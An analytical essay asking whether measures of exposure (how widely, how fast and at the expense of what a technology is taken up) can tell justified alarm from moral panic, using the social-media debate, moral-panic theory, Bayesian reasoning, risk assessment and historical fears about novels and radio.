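# Exposure Intensity as a Test for Telling Justified Technology Alarm from Moral Panic

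## The proposed test and what it is meant to separate

Many new technologies have met with public alarm, especially those that children took up. Some of these alarms were justified and others were mistaken, but people living through one have to judge it before the research is in. One possible test is exposure intensity, which covers how many people use a technology and for how long, how quickly they took it up, and what they stopped doing to make room for it. People who defend an alarm often cite such facts. The debate over smartphones and social media has most sharply raised the question of whether these facts can distinguish justified alarm from moral panic.

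Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and Zach Rausch, his chief researcher, argue that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in anxiety, depression and self-harm among teenagers that began in several countries in the early 2010s. Critics reply that adults always worry about new things. Creators' *Moral Panic?*, a September 2025 column, described police raids on pinball arcades and a senator's claim that comic books produced delinquents, and quoted the psychologist Chris Ferguson, who suspects "another moral panic". Jacob Mchangama and Jeff Kosseff gave an older example, the Athenian trial of Socrates for corrupting the young, in an article that Techdirt's *Free Speech Experts* discussed approvingly in April 2026. The dispute continued in June 2026 with the Washington Examiner's *It's time to pull the plug on America's latest moral panic*.

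In an interview with Greenfield (2024), *Is teen social media use a crisis or moral panic?*, Rausch granted that people who have studied past panics have reason to be wary, but said that this time "really is different". According to Rausch, teenagers went from spending very little time on platforms like Instagram, which launched in 2010, to spending four or five hours a day on them by 2015. Their social life moved onto the phone too, which changed how they dealt with friends, family and strangers in a way that Rausch said television never had. How well surveys support the figures for hours, and what effect those hours have, are separate questions.

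Haidt gave a longer version of this argument in *Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media* (2024), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. Haidt called the phone an "experience blocker" and said its main harm is that children no longer play unsupervised, sleep enough, or sit in a room with friends. Earlier generations watched two or three hours of television a day, by Haidt's estimate, which still left plenty of time for play. Haidt also said that phones took over childhood fastest in the rich English-speaking and Scandinavian countries, where religion and community had the weakest hold, and that teenagers' mental health declined most there.

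In an earlier essay, *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, Haidt compared social media to a bulldozer that levelled the places where teenagers used to meet. A girl who never opened Instagram would still find nobody at the mall. If the harm works that way, a comparison of heavy users with light users could show no difference, even if phones had caused the whole rise in mental illness. This is a fair point about method, but without that comparison, his case depends more on the fact that the change was very large and very fast.

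Besides exposure, Haidt and Rausch cite surveys, longitudinal studies, and experiments. Neither has proposed exposure as a general test for telling true alarms from false ones. The three-part test is a reconstruction from remarks like these, and they should not be held responsible for it. It is worth reconstructing because people are already applying the same reasoning to the next technology. Haidt told Cowen that artificial friends and lovers who never ask anyone to adjust to them would be "a complete disaster for human development". Cowen thought that too strong a term for something that had not happened yet. With hardly any outcomes to examine, they had little to argue from except the technology's expected reach and what it would replace.

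### Moral panic and the problem of proportion

A moral panic is a surge of public concern out of proportion to the actual threat. Stanley Cohen established the idea in sociology with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which examined the reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups who had clashed at English seaside resorts. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) sets out the sequence Cohen described. Some condition, episode or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in stereotyped form, editors, bishops and politicians man "the moral barricades", and accredited experts pronounce on causes and cures. The condition then disappears, sinks from view or gets worse. This sequence can occur even when the threat is real. Garland notes that Cohen never defined "panic", though Cohen clearly had in mind the ordinary sense of a sudden and excessive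 fear.

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist in 1994. A moral panic, on their account, has five features:

- concern, meaning that some reported conduct makes people anxious;
- hostility towards "folk devils", the people who get the blame;
- consensus that the threat is real and serious;
- disproportion between the concern and the threat;
- volatility, in that the whole thing flares up suddenly and can die down as fast.

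Four of these criteria describe only the reaction. A town that learned its water supply was poisoned would react suddenly, with anxiety, anger and broad agreement, and its reaction would be justified. Only disproportion compares the fear with the threat, so it is the criterion that makes "moral panic" a criticism. That criticism is limited, because Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) accept in the second edition of *Moral Panics* that the threat behind a panic may be genuine. They write that methamphetamine is a harmful drug, but that news reports of "instant addiction" after a single try may still have gone well past the evidence.

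Cohen later wanted to go further and allow for "good" moral panics about problems that people worry about too little, such as torture or pollution. *The Idea of Moral Panic*, by David, Rohloff and colleagues, reports that the media scholar Chas Critcher would regard the phrase "good moral panic" as a contradiction in terms. Critcher's usage is more useful for sorting cases because it reserves "moral panic" for excessive reactions, so that "justified alarm" can refer to alarm about a harm that good evidence later confirmed.

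A technology panic is a moral panic about a new technology. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, calls it a "technopanic" and traces it to threat inflation, a term from foreign policy studies for stirring up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Identifying threat inflation therefore requires a disinterested analysis of the threat.

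The criminologist P. A. J. Waddington made this point in 1986 about *Policing the Crisis* (1978), in which Stuart Hall and colleagues argued that British alarm about mugging in the early 1970s was a moral panic. They based their argument partly on crime figures. According to Sociology Twynham (2014), a site for sociology students, the nearest legal category, assault with intent to rob, rose by an average of 33.4 per cent a year from 1955 to 1965 but by only 14 per cent a year from 1965 to 1972. Mugging was therefore growing more slowly by the time the country became alarmed. The abstract of a later reprint, Waddington (1995), in *Mugging as a Moral Panic*, gives two objections. The first is that Hall and colleagues confused rates of change with increments of change. To illustrate with invented totals, a 33 per cent rise from 100 robberies adds 33 victims, while a 14 per cent rise from 1,000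 adds 140. The second is that they had no criterion of proportion, without which nobody can tell a panic from a sober appraisal of a real problem.

The second objection is the lasting problem. Anyone who calls a reaction disproportionate claims to know the size of both the reaction and the threat, but writers on moral panic had mostly studied the reaction.

Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, answered the critics with the case of LSD in the 1960s. They held that nobody can measure disproportion, but they also called the fear of LSD proportionate, which is itself a measurement. Goode measures disproportion by comparing harms and the reactions to them. Alcohol indisputably damages unborn children but drew little outrage, while claims about the damage done by crack cocaine drew enormous outrage and turned out to be false. This method works well when researchers know the harms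 on both sides of the comparison, but they don't yet know the harms of a new technology.

Goode also lists clues to disproportion that an observer could use earlier, such as atrocity stories that prove untrue, rare outcomes presented as typical, and overheated words. The first two are useful, but vocabulary is a poor guide because the same words can describe real dangers. "Epidemic" is on Goode's list and in the subtitle of Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, but doctors also used it for cholera.

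Garland takes a middle position that seems right. Evidence can more or less settle how much harm a thing does, but people will continue to disagree about how much moral outrage it deserves. The evidence can also contradict the sceptic. Garland gives the example of Philip Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics. Jenkins set out to show that child pornography on the internet was a minor problem and found that it was a substantial one.

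### Three measures of exposure

Exposure intensity is a candidate for the independent measure that Waddington found missing. Researchers can measure it early, while the harm is still unknown, and without taking a side on whether the harm is real.

*Scale of exposure* is the share of people who use a technology and the time each of them spends on it. Suppose nine homes in ten have an electric toothbrush and the same share have a television. If each person uses the toothbrush for four minutes a day and watches television for three hours, television produces forty-five times the exposure with the same number of users. Both parts of the measure need reporting, because very different patterns of use can give the same total. One person in ten using something for five hours a day gives the same total as everybody using it for thirty minutes, but a parent or a doctor would view the two cases very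 differently.

*Speed of adoption* is the number of years a technology takes to reach a given share of the population. If half the homes in a street had a microwave within five years of the first one, and dishwashers took thirty years to reach half, the microwave spread six times as fast. Fixing the share in advance avoids the confusion that Waddington found in the mugging figures. An app that goes from one million users to two million grows by 100%, while an app that goes from 100 million to 150 million grows by only 50% but gains fifty times as many new users.

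*Displacement* is the loss of time for other activities. Haidt's example is a boy who no longer goes to a friend's house after school because the game they both want to play requires each of them to sit at home with a headset. This is social displacement, the loss of contact with people, which Haidt and Rausch care about most. Long hours of use do not necessarily cause it. A radio that plays while someone cooks displaces almost nothing, and an hour on Instagram that replaces an hour alone with the television does not reduce time with other people.

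### What counts as a fear that proved right

Trying the test on past cases requires a verdict on each fear that does not depend on how loud the alarm was or how widely people used the technology. Each fear can be given one of three verdicts. It is *confirmed* if several kinds of study established the harm that people feared. It is *not confirmed* if researchers looked for that harm with suitable methods and did not establish it. It is *unresolved* if the studies conflict, or are too few or too weak to settle the question.

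The test requires several kinds of study because any single kind has weaknesses. Surveys often find that heavy users of social media are more depressed. The psychologist Candice Odgers, whose criticism of Haidt the Columbia Journalism Review summarised, interprets such links as reverse causation, in which young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or use them differently. A survey taken at one moment cannot rule this out. Experiments can, but they are usually short. Agreement between methods with different faults is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among many studies with the same fault.

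Haidt objects that the sceptics demand proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, when parents and legislators should use the civil standard and ask only whether the harm is more likely than not. That standard is reasonable for deciding what to do, since a school can sensibly lock phones away while the question is still open. It is a poor rule for judging past fears, though, because a test that counted every probable harm as confirmed would tend to favour the alarms with the most persuasive advocates.

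Each verdict applies to the particular harm that people feared. If comic books did not turn children into criminals, that fear is not confirmed, even if comics took time from homework or gave a few readers nightmares. A fear can also be confirmed in substance even if people wildly exaggerated the extent of the harm for years.

### Does intensity mark danger or cause alarm?

Haidt and Rausch's remarks suggest one reading of exposure intensity, that it identifies the real dangers. On this reading, people have time to adjust to small or slow changes, but not to one that takes hours out of every child's day within five years. Cowen replied that humanity has adjusted to farming, fire and cities, though all were far from easy in the early stages. Haidt conceded that this might happen again, but offered scurvy as a counterexample. Children whose diet lost all its vitamin C would not get used to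 it, and Haidt thinks that play and company are similar needs. The reading therefore depends on a claim about what children need, which counts of users or hours cannot establish. In a 2022 *Atlantic* essay, Haidt also allowed that worry about social media might fade after a few decades of conflicting studies, as it did with television.

Others instead treat intensity as the trigger for panic. The anthropologist Genevieve Bell, whom Thierer cites, argues that cultures sometimes adapt more slowly than technologies change, which makes panics more likely. Walsh (2020), in *Social media and moral panics*, treats social media as a successor to penny dreadfuls, pinball machines and "video nasties", and argues that changes in how people communicate often provoke moral unease. The psychologist Amy Orben has described a cycle of such panics. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) adds a psychological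 mechanism, in which personal experience with a technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) suggests that some current worries about AI may fade with familiarity, as worries about portable cameras did.

If these writers are right, a fast and widespread change would cause alarm whether or not it did any harm, so its speed and reach would be weak evidence that the alarm was justified. But people's lower fear of familiar technologies is weak evidence for the sceptics too. People who have grown up with a technology may fear it less because they know it is harmless, or because they have stopped noticing what it does.

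Others hold that intensity matters only after somebody has shown a hazard, meaning that the technology can cause the harm in question, regardless of how many people are exposed. Thierer asks for solid evidence behind the premises of any appeal to fear before lawmakers act on it. The researcher danah boyd, in an argument that Techdirt's *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms* recommends, separates the everyday risks of growing up online from harm that nobody could avoid. They are right that a technology that cannot cause a given harm will not cause it even among a billion users. Rausch, who shares the alarm, has made a similar point by noting that regulators pull a children's product off the market if it kills fifty children a year. They don't first ask how many households own one or how fast it sold. Haidt could accept all of this and answer that the studies have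 already shown the hazard. The critics deny that they have, and the number of users cannot settle that dispute.

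## What exposure can and cannot show in principle

A rash is good evidence of measles only if people without measles seldom have one. Doctors therefore judge a symptom by comparing how often it occurs in people with and without the disease. High exposure calls for the same comparison between justified alarms and moral panics. If nearly every justified alarm in history concerned something that most people used for hours a day, but nearly every moral panic did too, high exposure would be weak evidence that an alarm was justified.

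### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a sign appears when alarm is justified than when it is not. It enters into Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is simplest when written with odds, meaning the probability that an alarm is justified divided by the probability that it is not:

*odds after seeing the sign = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio*

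Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of alarms about new technologies are justified, and that high exposure appears in 90% of the justified ones and 80% of the panics. Before considering exposure, the odds that an alarm is justified are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio for high exposure is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.28, so a parent who learned that a technology had spread to almost every home would raise their probability that the alarm was justified from 20% to about 22%.

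Suppose instead that high exposure appears in 70% of justified alarms but only 20% of panics. The likelihood ratio is then 3.5, and the probability that a high-exposure alarm is justified rises to about 47%. High exposure is less common among justified alarms than in the first case, but it is much better evidence because so few panics have it. The calculation is easier to follow with counts of 100 alarms, of which 20 are justified and 80 are panics.

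| How often high exposure appears | Justified alarms with it | Panics with it | Chance of justified alarm if exposure is high | Chance if exposure is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of justified alarms, 80% of panics | 18 | 64 | 22% | 11% |
| 70% of justified alarms, 20% of panics | 14 | 16 | 47% | 9% |

In the first row, low exposure cuts the probability from 20% to 11%, a bigger shift than high exposure produces. If the real figures look like that row, the test is better at calming fears about little-used technologies than at confirming fears about popular ones, though people nearly always cite it to confirm fears about popular ones.

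The sign is still weak from a different starting point. Someone who thinks that half of all alarms are justified would go from 50% to 53%. Counting scale, speed and displacement as three signs doesn't help much either. If each had a likelihood ratio of 1.125 and they were independent, together they would raise the probability that an alarm is justified from 20% to about 26%. The true gain would be smaller because the signs are not independent. The hours that people spend on a new device must come from other activities, and a product that reaches most homes within five years has spread both quickly and widely.

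### Why panics tend to have high exposure too

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, gives one reason to expect something like the first row. The cycle has four stages. First, a society becomes worried about a new technology, often because people assume that technology drives social change and that they can do little to steer it. Second, politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. Third, the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no shared theory that carries over what earlier researchers learned about radio or television. Fourth, their results come too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology attracts the public's attention, and the cycle begins again.

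The first stage is relevant to the likelihood ratio. Orben argues that a technology becomes a concern as it takes up more of children's time, and that worry becomes widespread when more of the population starts to use it. Orben defines a technology panic more loosely than most sociologists would, as a time when intense worry about a technology grips the public, whether or not the worry is excessive. The mechanism should therefore apply to both justified and mistaken alarms. Orben did not compare these episodes with technologies that spread just as widely but caused no alarm, so the account suggests that a large share of panics likely involve high exposure but does not estimate that share.

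Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who was then a research director at the chip maker Intel, reached a similar conclusion when she asked why electricity had caused a moral panic and the fountain pen had not. In a "work-in-progress theory" quoted in Experientia's *Technology and moral panic*, she proposed that a technology causes panic if it changes, or at least could change, people's relationship to time, to space and to other people, and that it must meet all three conditions. Electric light met them. People feared, among other things, that lit windows would show predators when women and children were at home.

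Two of Bell's conditions closely resemble two of the measures. A technology that takes up hours of the day changes its users' relationship to time, and social displacement changes their relationship to other people. If Bell is right, Haidt and Rausch's evidence that phones are different also describes fairly well what sets off a panic.

Techdirt's *The Inevitability Of Techno Moral Panics* (2011) pointed out that comic books, video games and even chess caused alarm without clearly meeting the theory's conditions. A reader commented that the conditions also fit fridges, restaurants and yoga classes. Together, these objections show that the theory fails as a rule for predicting which technologies will cause panic. They count less against the weaker claim that people are more likely to be alarmed by things that change how they spend their time and who they spend it with. If that claim holds,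 high exposure will be common among panics.

Selection also limits the test. Exposure might help to separate harmful technologies from harmless ones across everything people have invented. Sorting only the technologies that caused alarm is harder, since most of them got noticed because many people were using them. In the same way, a hospital ward that admits only patients with a fever cannot use fever to tell malaria from flu, although fever is a good way to tell the sick from the healthy.

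The ratio could still be somewhat above one. A rare harm is easier to find among fifty million users than among fifty thousand, and popular technologies attract more research money, so fears about them are more likely to be confirmed. That would raise the figure for justified alarms even if popular technologies were no more dangerous than others. Only a count of past cases can show whether the real ratio is closer to 1.1 or 3.5.

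### Hazard, exposure and dose

Toxicologists have long distinguished how dangerous a substance is from how much contact people have with it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* treats these as separate steps. Hazard identification determines whether a chemical can cause a given harm. Dose-response assessment estimates how the likelihood and severity of that harm change with the dose. Exposure assessment measures how much of the chemical people encounter, how often and for how long. A final step combines the results to judge the risk. The framework comes from a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report, and as the EPA describes it, assessors can estimate exposure to a chemical that nobody has released yet. This is possible because exposure figures do not depend on whether the chemical is harmful.

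For many substances that cause cancer, the agency uses a simple product:

*cancer risk = exposure × slope factor*

Risk is the product of exposure and the slope factor, which is the extra risk that comes with each unit of exposure. If the slope factor is zero, the risk is zero however large the exposure. *Hazard and Risk*, teaching material for chemists by Duffus and Worth, makes the converse point that a substance nobody can come into contact with poses no risk, however poisonous it is. An argument from exposure establishes how much exposure there is, but not the slope factor.

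People also often confuse the number of people exposed with the dose each one receives. *The Environment and Disease* (Austin Bradford Hill, 1965) gives yearly death rates from lung cancer among British doctors: 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 for those who smoked 25 or more. This dose-response relation is strong evidence that smoking causes the disease. If twice as many doctors had smoked 15 to 24 a day, about twice as many of them would have died of lung cancer, but their death rate would still have been 1.39 per 1,000. The problem would have been bigger, but the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer would have been no stronger.

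Hill's lecture is best known for nine considerations for researchers to weigh before deciding that one thing causes another: the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, its specificity, temporality (which came first), biological gradient (the dose-response relation), plausibility, coherence with other known facts, experiment, and analogy. Hill wrote that none was indispensable, and he did not intend them as rules.

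The three measures of exposure resemble some of these:

- The time that each person spends on a technology is the dose in a biological gradient. To get the gradient itself, somebody has to find out how the light users and the heavy users are faring.
- Speed of adoption is relevant to temporality and coherence. A technology that spreads within five years leaves a clear date to compare with the start of a rise in illness, whereas one that spreads over fifty does not. Other things will have changed in those five years too.
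- Displacement makes a harm plausible by suggesting how it could come about. Children need sleep, so a device that keeps them awake could well hurt them.

Plausibility is the weakest of these supports. Hill thought researchers could not demand it, because what seems plausible depends on the knowledge of the day. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who found it absurd to blame typhus on vermin. A plausible explanation can also be wrong, and most people can think of a plausible way for a new gadget to harm a child.

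More fundamentally, Hill began with an association that was already "perfectly clear-cut", such as one between a dust in a workshop and a lung disease among the people who breathed it. His nine considerations help judge whether such an association is causal. Exposure intensity describes the dust and how many people breathe it, but not whether they develop the disease.

A test that treated low exposure as reassuring would have missed the hazard in one of Hill's cases, which involved few people. About a thousand men worked at, or drew pensions from, a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer, when about one death was expected from national rates, and eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when less than one was expected. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call the work there a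 grave industrial hazard.

Very high exposure can hide a harm. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, observed that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a cause of disease, studies that compare individuals within it will miss the cause and find only what makes some people more susceptible. Rose's example was soft drinking water, which may harm health. Everybody in Scotland has soft water, so a study confined to Scotland could not detect the effect, which showed up only when researchers compared Scotland with other parts of Britain. This is the valid part of Haidt's argument about the girl who finds nobody at the mall. Researchers can address the problem by comparing whole towns, schools or countries that took up the technology at different times. But the possibility of a hidden harm does not make a missing dose-response relation evidence of harm.

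Hazard cannot be neatly separated from the number of users when harms are collective in this way. A person's risk of lung cancer from smoking does not depend much on how many strangers smoke, but a teenager's loneliness without Instagram may depend heavily on how many classmates use it. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* points out that in most published trials, researchers ask one person to quit while that person's friends keep using social media, whereas critics are concerned with the effect on everyone at once. For such harms, the share of people who use a technology is part of the dose, so exposure bears on the hazard more directly than it would for a chemical. Researchers would still have to show that communities with more users are worse off, and that the higher use is the cause.

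### What exposure does establish

Exposure is needed to work out the stakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a product is harmful, meaning it would injure one user in every 1,000. With a million users, the expected number of victims is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05, or 50. With 100 million users it is 5,000, which is an average of a 95% chance that the product injures nobody and a 5% chance that it injures 100,000 people. The growth in users multiplies the expected victims by a hundred but leaves the probability that the alarm is justified at 5%.

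Hill also distinguished the size of a problem from the evidence for its cause. He used the differences between death rates to count the extra deaths from smoking, but preferred the ratios for judging whether smoking was responsible. Death rates among smokers were 8 to 32 times the rate among non-smokers.

When Rausch or Haidt cites the hours that teenagers spend on their phones, the argument is a good one if it means that a mistake would have very serious consequences, which sceptics sometimes miss. Someone who has read a hundred old newspaper stories about corrupting novels might reasonably conclude that the next such fear is probably wrong, and still want a careful study of something that half the world's children use every day.

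However, a product with a hundred times as many users also has a hundred times as many people who enjoy it, learn from it or use it to keep in touch with their grandparents. If the average user gains more than they lose, a ban does more harm when there are more users. Scale does clearly strengthen the case for research, because a good study costs about the same whether its answer matters to a million people or a hundred million.

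### Acting before the evidence is in

Speed of adoption matters for a different reason, Collingridge's dilemma, which the philosopher David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to control. By the time the bad effects are apparent, people and institutions have adapted to it, and control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow", in words that Orben quotes. Orben's example is the British attempt to keep children off pornographic websites by checking users' ages, which at that stage of the internet's adoption meant building databases of extremely sensitive personal information about adults.

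The faster a technology spreads, the less time there is between the two horns of the dilemma. In the Nature column *The fight to keep big tech in check*, Orben gave the example of TikTok, which launched in the United Kingdom in 2018 and had 17.7 million monthly users there two years later, or 26% of the population. Good causal evidence takes years to collect, so even researchers who began on the day of the launch would have struggled to finish in time. In practice they begin later because, by Orben's account, grants for this work arrive only once public concern has passed a critical level.

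Amy Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias think that this delay also perpetuates itself. Their paper *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025) begins with the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, aged 14. A London coroner found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death, while scientists were still debating whether and how such technologies do harm. According to a summary of their argument by the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack the money and data to produce causal evidence in time. Without that evidence, governments struggle to regulate, which gives the companies even less reason to pay for the research.

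Their remedy is "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold for starting to test safeguards. The threshold would fall further if a company obstructed independent research or kept its own safety tests secret. They also propose public registries where people could report harms, like those for polluted rivers. Accepting a low threshold for testing does not require believing that the harm is real. In January 2025, for example, Orben told worried parents in London that the evidence did not show social media to be the main driver of worsening mental health among children, and a few months later called for quicker testing of ways to make social media safer.

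Haidt goes further and asks parents and legislators to act on a version of Pascal's wager. He argues that acting on a false alarm would do minimal, reversible harm, while wrongly listening to the sceptics would do much greater harm that is harder to undo. This is a form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden on a product's maker to show that it is safe.

The logic is sound if its assumptions hold. If a restriction would prevent all the harm, it is worth imposing when the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of the restriction. If the restriction costs each user the equivalent of £10 and the harm, if real, would cost each user £100 on average, lawmakers should act on any probability above 10%. Ten times as many users would multiply both totals by ten and leave the threshold at 10%. Rapid adoption can strengthen the case for acting soon, since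 the restriction may cost £10 per user this year and £50 once schools, employers and friends all rely on the product. But the threshold depends on the cost of the restriction, which Haidt's argument assumes is small.

Hill similarly wanted stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm if the suspicion behind them proved wrong. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because little would be lost by a mistake. Fair evidence might justify changing the oil in a factory. Hill wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, or the fats and sugar that they liked. But Hill insisted that the scientific verdict itself should not depend on its consequences.

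Orben objects that the precautionary principle is an extreme and laborious solution that could hold back useful technology and tends to count harms while leaving out benefits. Thierer adds that restriction keeps people from learning how to cope. These objections partly weaken the claim that a false alarm does almost no harm. The British government announced plans in June 2026 to ban under-16s from the major platforms, and experts consulted for Dazed's *Is a social media ban the answer?* (2026) warned that this could create new risks. A majority of the children surveyed for LSE's *Social Media Bans* agreed that an age ban would limit their freedom and rights. Some harms are also irreversible, since repealing an age check would not undo the leak of a list of who visited which website. The World Happiness Report (2026) warns of unintended harm from policies that rest on overstated evidence.

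The wager also applies equally to every alarm. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham defended restrictions on comic books by comparing children to plants, and wrote that a good gardener who finds one sick plant will "spray the whole field". Anyone who accepts that argument for phones needs another reason to reject it for comics. Haidt would rightly point to the studies, but then his case rests on the studies rather than the wager.

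Orben prefers Collingridge's own answer, which is to favour ways of developing a technology that are "highly flexible, insensitive to error, and easy to correct", so that society can still change it after it has spread. Orben also takes from Collingridge the idea of monitoring a policy continually and correcting it as results come in. One group of researchers would recommend a measure early, on incomplete evidence, and another would monitor it and say when to change it. A phone ban that started in half of a city's schools, and in the other half a year later, would suit this arrangement. It would protect some children immediately if the alarm was right, cause a year's inconvenience if it was wrong, and produce the comparison between whole schools that Rose's argument requires.

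## Fears about novels, radio, comic books and video games

People who regard the alarm about social media as a moral panic usually point to earlier fears about novels, radio, comic books and video games. Most people now think those fears were silly, but it is hard to use them to find out how often a mistaken alarm comes with high exposure. For some of them nobody measured the exposure properly, and for others hardly anybody studied the harm.

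### Novels

Orben recounts that as novels became popular in the eighteenth century, critics warned of a "reading mania" that led to recklessness and immorality. German writers called it *Lesesucht*, or reading addiction. They worried most about women and the young, and the book they feared most was Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero shoots himself over a hopeless love. Leipzig banned it in 1775 for fear that readers would copy him.

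Nobody surveyed eighteenth-century novel readers, so historians have to work from signatures in parish registers, print runs and the catalogues of lending libraries. Rudolf Schenda, a historian of popular reading, estimated that about 15% of people in central Europe could read well enough to count as potential readers in 1770, and about 25% in 1800. Many of them would have read the Bible or an almanac but never a novel. Print runs can understate readership, since a single copy might pass through dozens of hands. There are no usable figures for how long people read each day or what they gave up to do it. Historians also disagree about whether there was a "reading revolution". Rolf Engelsing proposed around 1970 that people stopped rereading a few devotional books and began reading new ones in quick succession, but later historians found many readers who did both.

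If Schenda's estimate is roughly right, the alarm began when most people could not have read a novel. This suggests that panics don't need high exposure across a whole population. The share of novel readers must have been far higher among the daughters of prosperous families, whom the critics had in mind. The level of exposure therefore depends on which group is counted, and a person defending an alarm can usually find a group with high exposure.

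Cheap Victorian fiction had a wider readership. In *A Brief History of Moral Panics Concerning Kids and Their Chosen Media*, the psychologist Peter Gray cites an estimate that Britain had about 100 publishers of "penny dreadfuls" by 1850. He writes that nearly all boys and some girls read these serials about detectives, criminals and vampires, though "nearly all boys" is an impression, since there was no survey of readers. Moralists blamed the serials for petty theft in London, and an American newspaper blamed dime novels for a 14-year-old's suicide. Gray regards the alarm about social media as the latest in this series.

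No study from the period tested any of these fears. The fear that *Werther* led readers to suicide is less absurd than it sounds. A 2020 *BMJ* review by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% after heavy news coverage of a celebrity's suicide. But the review covered reports of real deaths, so it is weak evidence about fiction. Whether the fears about novels were justified remains unresolved, even though hardly anyone would now stop a teenager from reading one.

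### Radio

Radio is the first of the four with national exposure figures. The most striking come from the psychologist Paul Dennis's *Chills and thrills* (1998), which Orben cites to show how suddenly radio arrived. By these figures, Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922 and 1.5 million a year later, a 250-fold increase.

The figure for 1922 is almost certainly wrong. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets* lists 60,000 households with a radio that year, ten times the supposed number of sets. In *Retail Radio Sales in the United States, 1922-1949*, the trade editor O. H. Caldwell (1950) estimated that shops sold 100,000 sets in 1922 and that 400,000 were in use, including home-built ones.

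| Year | Sets, from Dennis | Sets in use, from Caldwell | Households with a set, from the Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 6,000 | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| 1923 | 1.5 million | 1.1 million | 400,000 |
| 1932 | 17 million | 18 million | 18.5 million |
| 1940 | 44 million | 51 million | 28.5 million |

The series roughly agree by 1932, but the increase from 1922 to 1923 is 250-fold in the first, less than threefold in the second and less than sevenfold in the third. Growth measured from almost nothing depends heavily on the starting figure, while the time taken to reach half of all homes depends on it much less. The Census Bureau counted 16.7 million households with a radio in 1931, a little over half of the roughly 30 million in the country. Westinghouse had opened its Pittsburgh station KDKA about eleven years earlier, in November 1920, according to Scott's *The History of the Radio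 Industry in the United States to 1940*. Radio spread fast for its time, but it took about a decade to reach half of all homes, far longer than the first pair of figures suggests.

Radio spread unevenly. In 1930, half of urban families owned a set but only 21% of farm families did, and ownership ranged from 63% of homes in New Jersey to 5% in Mississippi, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications.

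Children who had a radio listened to it a great deal. Orben reports that children in New York, where about nine in ten households owned a radio by 1936, listened for one to three hours a day. *Classification of Educational Radio Research* (1941), a review, put the average at two to three hours in several parts of the country. Johnson's *Children's Radio Programs* (1947) is a teacher's survey of 300 pupils in Connecticut. It cites a Washington study in which listening peaked between the ages of 12 and 15 at 17 hours 48 minutes a week, or about two and a half hours a day, and then fell by nearly half. It also describes a 1933 survey of 286 younger children at a school in Scarsdale, a suburb of New York, in which only three never listened.

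Time's *Radio Who Listens* reported in 1940 that homes that tuned in daily had the radio on for an average of 5.1 hours a day. CBS had prepared that figure for an advertiser. It measures how long the set was on in a home where three people typically heard it at some point in the day, so it doesn't show that any one child listened for five hours.

The record is weakest on what radio displaced. Scott writes that theatres dared not open until the comedy *Amos 'n' Andy* had finished, which suggests that it could keep people at home, though perhaps only while it was on. The *Classification of Educational Radio Research* listed what adults gave up to listen as unknown, and included the question of whether pupils would neglect their studies for a good broadcast. Johnson tabulated what else pupils did while the radio was on, so some of their listening probably displaced very little.

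Mothers in Scarsdale complained, in Time's *Education Mothers v. Curdlers*, that radio programmes "shatter nerves, stimulate emotions of horror, and teach bad grammar". Their children voted for the thrillers, and one asked for "a blood-curdling murder". Other parents blamed the serials for nightmares and neglected homework, and some people thought gangster stories taught boys to commit crimes. Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, wrote in 1935 that no lock would keep radio, this intruder, out of the home, a complaint much like those made about phones.

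The best-known research supporting the alarm is by Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and published the results in *The Journal of Pediatrics* in 1941. According to Orben, Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, which they consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The heavier consumers were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health. Gray puts the share of addicts at three-quarters, which may include milder cases.

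Preston's dose-response pattern is only weak evidence that the alarm was justified. Nervous children who sleep badly may turn to the radio for company, which would produce the same pattern even if radio did no harm. The study also combined radio with films, so it is impossible to tell which was responsible for any effect. There was also no agreed test for addiction to radio serials, and a standard that classes most children as severe addicts probably measures how much they like the programmes.

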